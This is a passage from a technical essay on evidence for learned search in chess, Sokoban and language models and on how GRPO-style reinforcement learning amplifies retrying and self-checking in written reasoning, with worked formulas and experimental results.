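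Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess model without self-play. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result.

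In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training values. Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when a tree search with 400 simulations guided its choice of move. One pass through a network can therefore reproduce much of what a search finds, but searching before each move still makes play much stronger.

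Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the transformer's internals, so its strength is evidence of good amortised optimisation but does not show whether it searches. Their setup also includes a small external search, because a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value. Among 9-million-parameter networks, one that named the best move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that valued each move, but most of that gap arose because the first had fewer training examples. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. If the network searched layer by layer, one might expect 32 layers to help more, though the layers also had to be narrower.

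### Plans that form and change in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning nobody gave them a planner or a model of the game's rules. Taufeeque and colleagues' agents, for example, lost 0.1 points for each step and gained 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle.

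The network, called DRC, has three layers that run three times before each move. Its memory carries over between these runs, called *ticks*, and between moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' readings for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

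These routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels the network first formed an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. In others it reassigned a box to a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

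They then tested whether the agent uses these plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the agent's activations to mark the short route's squares as "never" and to mark the first step of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in at most 34% of trials on average.

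Extra thinking time also helps the agent solve levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six waiting steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, mainly by preventing the agent from pushing a box too early. The agent had also learned to give itself more time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Its plans improved faster during these detours than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early detours. When the researchers trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the walking in circles.

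### How the Sokoban network settles on a route

Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the network searches. They found no representation of how good each plan was and no evidence that the network held several plans at once, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. Their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found both, or something close to them. It traced the plan to particular *channels* of the network's memory, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. A high number on a square in a "down" channel, for example, means that a box there will go down.

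The network builds a route in the following steps:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights pass this activation on to the neighbouring square in the same direction, or into another channel when the route has to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can take over.
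4. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route became slightly stronger and quickly shut down the other, but both stayed active after they removed the weights that link the two directions. Clearing the memory of all 59 channels that carry routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

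This network has a good claim to pass all three tests for search. It represents alternative routes, and the strength of their activation determines which one is chosen. As with the softmax, the same number both represents a route and ranks it, but here the number changes as information arrives from further along the route, and an obstacle at the far end can remove a first step that looked promising. The evaluation is crude because it does not measure a route's length, and shorter routes are usually chosen only because they connect to the box sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

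They conclude that the agent is a learned optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The agent does seem to search, but it is less clear that it meets the requirement for an explicitly represented objective, because its preference for short routes exists only in how fast activation spreads.

Loops may not be essential even in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in an agent with a *ResNet*, a network that passes each board through a fixed stack of layers without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced actions in a ResNet, but they did not find the other planning behaviour they had seen in DRC.

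### A language model that repeats its layers

Huginn is a pretrained language model with 3.5 billion parameters and a loop in the middle. Two layers, P, process the input, four layers, R, run as many times as the user chooses, and two more, C, turn the result into a prediction. Starting from random numbers s₀, the computation is

e = P(x), s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, K, p_i = softmax(C(s_i))

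With K = 30, a token passes through 124 layers, though the model stores weights for only eight. The loop therefore eases the depth limit of ordinary transformers, and the network doesn't have to learn the same operation again in each layer. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops during training, so the model's final layers can produce a prediction after any loop.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to follow Huginn's answers to 260 four-choice questions over 30 loops. They averaged the results over 25 orderings of the options. Asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and later "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it preferred one answer for at least three loops, then another for at least three. The new answer was correct in 52% of switches. The model took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were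 plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. When none of the options was correct, its probabilities stayed spread out.

Cui and Ye call this search with backtracking, but a change in the leading answer is weak evidence of error correction, because slow convergence could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network adds up a quick signal from word association and a slower one from stored knowledge. "Fish" would lead at first and "echinoderm" would overtake it, without the network ever evaluating and rejecting "fish". Plausible wrong options would also take longer to overtake. Leela's preferred move also changes from layer to layer, and in the overridden puzzles the last change is to a worse move.

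The accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. Cui and Ye report that cases with a switch were 34% more accurate than the others. If 52% of the switching cases ended correctly and the 34% is a relative difference, the other cases were right about 39% of the time. But these are different sets of cases, and whatever makes a model switch on a question may also make the question easier to get right. A better test would be to prevent the switch and see whether accuracy falls. Cui and Ye also report that 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, against a chance rate of 25%. Their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the fairer comparison is 33%. The pattern is still clear, but it shows which answer the model tends to favor first, not how it switches to another.

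In terms of the three tests, the question supplies the candidates, and the probabilities show how strongly the model favours each. Nobody has identified a separate evaluation of the candidates in the activations, or changed one to see whether the answer changes too.

Other work on Huginn found little sign of hidden step-by-step reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer at once. If it worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have become prominent before the final answer, 7. In the 67 suitable questions that Huginn got right, both numbers became more prominent together in the early loops. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, going from 4 loops to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.11% to 4.93%, and further loops did not help. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% with strict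 marking and 38.13% with lenient marking.

The decoding method strongly affected what Lu and colleagues could read from Huginn's activations. One decoder turned the activations after the fourth repeated layer into unrelated words such as "friendships", while Huginn's own final layers turned the same activations into numbers. Lu and colleagues therefore do not rule out hidden steps that their methods missed. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped models often do better than larger ordinary ones on popular benchmarks, but Huginn's results give little reason to think that adding a loop to a text predictor is enough to make it search.

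### Continuous thoughts and several paths at once

Another way to add a loop is to feed the model's last activations back in as the next input, without first turning them into a word. Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a language model that does this, in 2024. The vector fed back, called a *continuous thought*, is attractive for search because it can hold more than a token can. On the six-place map, a written step has to name either B or C, but a continuous thought could represent both, then D and E, and then F. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues showed in theory that such vectors can hold several search frontiers at once. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that continuous thoughts can outperform written reasoning on tasks that benefit from backtracking or exploring many branches.

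Later work has questioned whether models use continuous thoughts this way. Cheng and Zhang describe two studies from 2026 which found that similar patterns arise in models without recurrence, and that the patterns do not always affect the answer. Probes are known to sometimes detect patterns that a model does not use.

Cheng and Zhang ran interventions on small transformers trained from scratch. Given a network of one-way links, the models had to determine which of two places could be reached from a starting point. Cheng and Zhang trained all the models on routes of 3 to 6 steps, then tested them on routes of 7 to 12. Two models that used six continuous thoughts and learned only from the correct answers, with no reward or worked steps, did best on the longer routes. A model trained to write out the shortest route before answering did worst, though it had been accurate on the shorter routes.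 It tended to choose its first step by the number of links going into and out of each neighbour, a shortcut that stopped working on longer routes.

The clearest evidence came from a model that had to answer from the six vectors without looking back at the problem. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems in which swapping two links changed the correct answer, then copied one thought vector from the first problem into the run on the second. This often changed the model's answer to that of the first problem. Copying an early vector was enough when the swapped links were near the start, but only later vectors worked for links further along, as expected if the vectors carried a growing set of reachable places. The effect was less clear in the other continuous-thought model, which could still read the problem while answering.

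This is again the method of reachable sets, with a loop instead of separate layers. It passes the three tests about as well as the network that Saparov and colleagues analyzed, and has the same limitation because every training example was a search problem.

### What loops and reward contribute

| Network | Learned from | Loops? | Candidates | Does an evaluation decide between them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
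| Leela's policy network | Visit counts from a tree search | No | At least two lines of play | Often, but late layers can override it |
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Reward | Yes | Alternative routes | Yes, though the evaluation is crude |
| Huginn | Text | Yes | Four options in the question | Unknown |
| Cheng and Zhang's small model | Correct answers | Yes | Sets of reachable places | Yes |

A network can learn in-pass search, or something close to it, without reward. Leela's policy network learned from targets that a search program had produced, and Cheng and Zhang's models learned from correct answers. In both cases, someone or something else had to solve the training problems first. The Sokoban agents had no solved levels to copy, so they had to find solutions by acting and learned from reward which attempts had worked.

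Leela looks ahead with 15 separate layers, so loops are not strictly necessary either. Loops help most on problems that need more steps than those in training, such as the larger Sokoban boards and the longer routes. A loop also lets the network use extra time to keep improving the same plan.

The networks with the strongest evidence of search were all trained on problems where looking ahead often changes the answer. Huginn was trained mostly on text, where looking ahead seldom does, and this may explain its results better than the lack of reinforcement learning. But Huginn also differs from the Sokoban agents in size, architecture and task, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of the same looped network on the same puzzles, one to imitate solutions and the other from reward.

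Such an experiment might find that both networks plan but only the one trained with reward walks in circles to gain time to compute. Efficient solutions contain no detours, so a network trained to copy them would have no examples of them to learn from. Reward can reinforce a detour that only adds computing time, if the extra computation leads to success often enough to make up for the extra steps.

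## How reinforcement learning selects for written search

A language model gets more computation by writing more text, so writing a failed attempt and then a second one can serve the same purpose as the Sokoban agents' detours. Pretraining text contains some of these retries, and reinforcement learning can make a model write them far more often. A single training step shows why.

### One training step

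Developers train most reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer automatically. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model writes answer y, including its chain of thought, to problem x. Training maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, as before. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as guess and check. The model writes guesses, a checker scores them, and training applies the next-token loss to the guesses, weighted by their scores.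 This update is close to the pretraining update, except that the model writes the text it is trained on.

A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes G separate answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r_i, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
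3. The training program computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward relative to the group: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

The update maximises the group's average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i), minus the KL penalty. Here ρ_i is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing ρ_i outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

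Suppose the model writes eight answers to the six-place map and two of them reach F. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If one of the correct answers is the trace A, B, D, B, A, C, E, F, the update makes the whole trace more likely, including the wrong turn to B. The update doesn't identify the return from D as the useful part. The model has to learn the value of turning back over many problems, as answers that turn back from dead ends succeed more often than answers that stop there.

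A model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. To train R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, and at 0.1% only about 1.6% do. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of this method that keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers.

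### What imitation copies and reward amplifies

Next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 5% of the solutions in one kind of document contain a retry, a well-trained base model should retry in about 5% of its own solutions when continuing such a document, regardless of how much retrying helps. A prompt that resembles a debugging thread may raise the rate, because retries are more common there. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which the rate of each reasoning style converges to its share of the training examples.

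Tsilivis and colleagues tested the difference by training networks to give the product of a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples wrote out the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the result. Networks learn the long form easily, but the short form is so hard that in practice they guess. With lists of 50 numbers and the long form in 25% of examples, a small transformer still did no better than chance under greedy decoding after 12.8 million examples. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% after a small number of further examples, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

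The network had already learned the long form but used it only as often as its training data did. In a simple form of the training, the network writes answers and then learns by imitation from the correct ones. Long answers are always right and short ones half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. If p_n is the share of long answers after n rounds, then

p_{n+1} = 2p_n / (1 + p_n)

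The share of long-form answers rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46% over four rounds. Greedy decoding switches to the long form once the share passes one third, so accuracy here jumps in the fourth round. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model built from linear predictors.

Computing a running product doesn't involve exploring alternatives, so this result shows that reinforcement learning selects for longer computation, but not that it selects for search. This selection also depends on what the networks have already learned by imitation. In the hardest multiplication task, which used seven-digit numbers and showed worked steps in only 10% of examples, the networks never learned to write out the steps, so reinforcement learning had no worked solutions to reinforce.

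Sampling from the model also gives it practice at retrying after its own mistakes. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a network to imitate his driving in a racing game. He seldom left the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to get back there, and its small errors compounded until the car went off the track. A base model has a similar problem after its own mistakes, which may look unlike the mistakes people write down. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own errors, and reward favours the continuations that recover.

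### Answering once or trying again

Suppose a model can answer a problem in one of two styles. A direct answer is right with probability 0.2. In the other style, the model makes an attempt, checks it, and tries again if it is wrong, up to five times. If the attempts are independent and the checking is perfect, this style fails only when all five attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672

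At first, the model uses the second style 5% of the time. It chooses a style the same way for every problem, and there are too many problems for it to memorise their answers.

Let q_s be the share of style s after training, π₀(s) its starting share and p_s its success rate. Training maximises

Σ_s q_s p_s − β Σ_s q_s log(q_s / π₀(s))

Setting the derivative to zero, with the shares constrained to add up to 1, gives

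q_s ∝ π₀(s) · exp(p_s / β)

Chen and colleagues derive this formula for reasoning styles with fixed success rates, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same result for whole answers. The odds of retrying start at 5 to 95, and training multiplies them by exp((0.672 − 0.2)/β) = exp(0.472/β). With β = 0.2, the factor is 10.6 and the model ends up retrying about 36% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is over 12,000 and the share is above 99%. Overall accuracy in the second case rises from 22% to about 67%, even though training adds no examples of retrying and neither style gets better at solving problems.

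Now take away the ability to check. The model may still make five attempts, but it cannot tell which of them is right, so whichever it submits is right with probability 0.2. The advantage is gone and the odds do not change. A poor checker lies in between. If it accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones, the success rate is 0.33:

| Checking | Success rate when retrying | Final share at β = 0.2 | Final share at β = 0.05 |
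|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.672 | 36% | Above 99% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers | 0.33 | 9% | 41% |
| None | 0.2 | 5% | 5% |

So reward selects for retries only to the extent that the model can evaluate its attempts, which is the second requirement for search. A model gains nothing by writing "wait, let me try another way" and guessing again if it can't tell which guess is better.

Taking the most common of several answers can partly replace checking them, if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. This doesn't help much when the model is usually wrong. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack or correct itself,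 but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

Independence between attempts matters as much as checking. If each new attempt repeated the first mistake, five attempts would succeed no more often than one. The retrying model makes 3.36 attempts on average, and the reward in this example does not penalize the extra ones. A penalty of 0.2 per extra attempt would eliminate the advantage of retrying.

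The assumption about memorising is just as important. If the model could adjust its answer to each problem separately, training would multiply the odds of every correct answer by exp(1/β), including answers given without search. At β = 0.05 that factor is almost 500 million, so the model would learn the answers themselves, another case of amortised optimisation, and retrying would add little reward. Reward favours a general habit of searching when the problems are too varied for learned answers to cover them.

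### How fast a rare style spreads

In practice β is often tiny. DeepSeek used 0.04 in 2024 and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty held the model near its starting point only for the first 400 steps. With such settings the formula predicts that the best style will take over almost completely, but it describes only the end of training, not how long it takes to get there.

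Without the penalty, and with one adjustable score θ_s for each style, the expected push on that score is

∂J/∂θ_s = q_s · (p_s − p̄)

where p̄ is the model's current average success rate. At a starting share of 5%, the push on retrying is 0.05 × (0.672 − 0.224) = 0.022. At 0.1% it is nearly fifty times weaker, and at zero there is none. The same reward can therefore transform one base model quickly and barely affect another that seldom retries.

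A moderately successful alternative slows the shift to retrying further. Suppose a third style, working carefully through the problem once, succeeds half the time and is much more common than retrying. Training first favours the careful style, which raises the average success rate and shrinks retrying's advantage over it. Chen and colleagues prove that this delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best style becomes rarer. They recommend first training on examples of the best style to raise its starting share.

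They also compared models before and after RLVR on number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics. After RLVR, the models used the most successful styles of answer more often, while the success rate within a style often stayed about the same. A language model sorted the answers into styles on two of the three tasks, so the categories are not entirely reliable. The worked example assumes that training changes only the choice of style, which is a reasonable first approximation given these results. But reward could also improve the attempts or the checks.

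### Three meanings of "RL with search"

People use the phrase "reinforcement learning with search" for quite different things:

| What people mean | Who or what evaluates the candidates? | Does it remain after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers to each training problem | The answer checker | No |
| A learned habit of written search | The model, in its own text | Yes |
| Tree search over partial answers | A program, usually with a learned estimate of their value | Only if the program also runs at answer time |

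GRPO always samples many answers, but it could run on a model that never backtracks, and might only improve that model's direct answers. The checker also has the correct answer during training, but the finished model does not. A model that searches in its text must therefore evaluate its own attempts, which is why the retrying style needed its own check even though the training program checked every final answer.

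The categories can overlap. *TreeFlex* (2026) trains agents that navigate their own search trees, choosing which point to return to. It treats a complete search as one answer in a GRPO group and does not reward any particular tree shape. The agent can learn when branching helps, though the tree is part of the system its developers built.

### Tree search inside training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the best-known success of tree search in training. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules of each game. As in Leela's training, a tree search guided by the network plays against itself, and the network learns to match the search's choices and predict each game's result. The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, so imitating it improves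 the network, and the improved network guides a better search. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish at chess, and it later played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

Such training gives far more detailed feedback than GRPO. If the network at A on the six-place map prefers B, but nine tenths of the search's visits go to C, the network receives a target of 0.9 for C at that step, whereas GRPO would give it one number for the whole route.

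DeepSeek tried this approach for R1 and dropped it. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, ran a tree search over them guided by a pretrained value model, and used the solutions to train both models again. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that a chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, whereas the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but then it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second is that the search relies on the value model to judge unfinished reasoning at every step, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough to keep the cycle of improvement going. Search with the pretrained value model did help at answer time, and DeepSeek stresses that the failed attempt doesn't prove the approach cannot work.

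Other groups have had more success. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* cites several systems that alternate between searching for good reasoning and training on it. These systems mostly use the search to produce data for imitation. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), putting tree search into the reinforcement learning itself was still largely open as a research area in June 2026.

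The methods that review describes let the model write an answer, then branch at the tokens where its predictions were uncertain rather than at every step. If six of eight continuations through C reach F and only two of eight through B do, training can credit the choice at A without a separate value model. TreeRL gets its step-by-step signals from the tree in roughly this way. TreePO reuses the computation for the shared beginnings of its branches, which reduces the compute needed for sampling by up to 43%. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) also rewards branches for differing from their siblings, and reports that more problems become solvable within a given number of samples.

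These methods partly avoid DeepSeek's second problem because finished answers are much easier to check than unfinished ones. The resulting model can still answer in a single line of text without backtracking.

### Finding routes that the examples lack

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, return to the setting of *ALPINE*, where a network learns one fixed map from example routes. They assume that its next move depends only on the current place i and the destination j. Let N(i, j, k) count how often the examples move from i to k on the way to j. Imitation then has its lowest loss when

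p(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ_k′ N(i, j, k′)

The network learns to associate moves with destinations in proportion to how often they occur together. If no example headed for F passes through A, then any behaviour at A when the destination is F fits the examples equally well.

The researchers then consider policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. They prove that with a reward of 1 for a valid route, 0 for any other and no KL penalty, the loss is the same as for imitating only the correct routes the model has just written. All the benefit must therefore come from the data. If the model guesses the route from A through C and E to F, that route becomes training data, even though no example contained it.

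One test used a one-layer transformer and a random map of 100 places, with about 20% of the connected pairs in the training set. Further training to imitate the same examples steadily lowered accuracy on the pairs left out of the training set, while training with policy gradients raised it. In a separate test, each place on the map represented an arrangement of toy blocks, and each road represented a legal move. The model learned the rare moves poorly through imitation and better through reinforcement learning.

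This explains how reward can teach a model something its examples lack, but the model does not learn written search. A network whose next move depends only on its current place and its destination cannot take into account that it has already visited D, so it cannot run a depth-first search. Its exploration happens during training and improves the map it has learned.

### How reward narrows the choices

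Policy gradients also tend to make a model less varied. Suppose two correct routes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong routes make up the remaining 0.1. The formula for the expected push gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the first route and 0.03 for the second, so the gap between them widens although both are right. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their plain policy gradient, variety is expected to keep falling even after the model makes no more mistakes. Whichever correct route the model samples becomes more likely, and nothing restores the others. In their experiment, the model ended with a single route for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then declined. GRPO would stop changing the model once it made no more mistakes, since a group of answers that are all correct has no advantages, but the model can lose much of its variety before then.

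The KL penalty should in theory prevent this. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the ratio between the two routes would stay two to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why that may fail in a real network, which often cannot produce all the correct answers without also producing some wrong ones. When β is small, always giving one safe answer scores better than giving varied answers with occasional errors. A larger β preserves more variety, but Wang and colleagues found it also limited accuracy.

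Another option is to change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common. Wang and colleagues studied Q-learning, which trains the network's score for each move to estimate the reward that will follow, so all the good moves from a place end up with equal scores. But this required feedback on every step. When the network received a reward only for the complete route, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

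Loss of variety can damage written search directly, because a retry needs a new candidate. It can also affect the words that begin a retry. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that standard GRPO largely stopped a model from writing "wait" or "perhaps" at low probability. The words remained mostly where the model was already likely to write them. This happens because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a sensible "wait" in an answer that ends up wrong is penalised along with the error. When the researchers protected such words from this penalty, training stayed stable for longer, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.66 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method.

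## Training experiments on backtracking and checking

Reward can only strengthen a behavior that appears at least occasionally in a model's own answers, so a reasoning model's retries must have an earlier source. That source could be pretraining text or worked examples that developers add after pretraining. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing one stage of training and keeping the rest the same.

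### R1-Zero and its base model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving it examples of long reasoning. The prompt specified only that the reasoning go inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and the reward depended only on whether the answer and tags were correct. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the answers also grew longer, with more reflection and more exploration of alternatives, and at one point the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often. In one solution, it interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returned to the original equation.

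DeepSeek credits these changes to reward alone, but one jump in length and accuracy came at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek also reports no comparison run from a base model that never reflected, so we can't tell from its result where the habit of reflecting came from.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, with the same prompt. Some of its answers already contained "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, also produced some answers with self-reflection. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have increased a behavior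 that was already present.

Liu and colleagues counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" and GPT-4o-mini also judged it reflective. One answer they rejected shows how reflection differs from search. Asked for the greatest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, a model tested 496, found that it is not divisible by 3, and then tested 492, which works. The model did not re-examine its reasoning, so the answer is not reflective, but it is written search by the working definition because the model checked two candidates and chose between them by the result.

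Answers that included reflection were not reliably more accurate either. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly.

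Some of the growth in length may come from the training formula. GRPO usually divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, for example, the penalty per token is −0.0058 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, when training Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers still grew as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once improvement slowed, and wrong answers were much shorter than with standard GRPO.

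### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, controlled for what the base model wrote before reinforcement learning. They examined 18 training runs that started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Before training, these models used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below that rate in 17 of the runs. In one run, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while the word appeared 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not replace it.

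The exception, a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had learned to do this in pretraining but rarely did.

Supervised training produced the word "wait" much more reliably. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from base models that did not use the word, 13 adopted it. The developers of the open model OLMo-3 released checkpoints from each training stage, so the change can be traced more closely. The model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after *mid-training*, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. This fits the earlier formula, in which the push on a style is proportional to how often the model already uses it. The details of training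 also matter, since a simpler version of GRPO with no KL penalty, run from the same base model, did not raise the rate.

These results can be consistent with the finding that Qwen2.5 base models reflect. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of phrases because it produced too many false positives, and the Qwen2.5 models used phrases such as "check again" and "re-evaluate" instead. A model can also learn to correct itself without such phrases. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-Zero's training by Xie and colleagues in which the model developed complex self-correction without R1-Zero's conversational "wait".

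A model can also write "Wait" without changing its approach. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it wrote none in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they allowed much longer answers, so the length limit was not the cause. The word had probably served no purpose, so the reward gave the model no incentive to keep it.

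To test whether "wait" responds to mistakes, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error planted in the last step. They recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences:

| Partial solution | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Without an error | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Reinforcement learning thus made the word more common and more closely associated with errors. The association with errors is better evidence of checking than a word count, although the test did not measure whether the model then fixed the error.

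Automated judges cannot safely replace such tests. In a sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human experts found that the share revising an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One language model's labels showed the share falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's showed a rise, as the experts had found.

### Priming a model to backtrack

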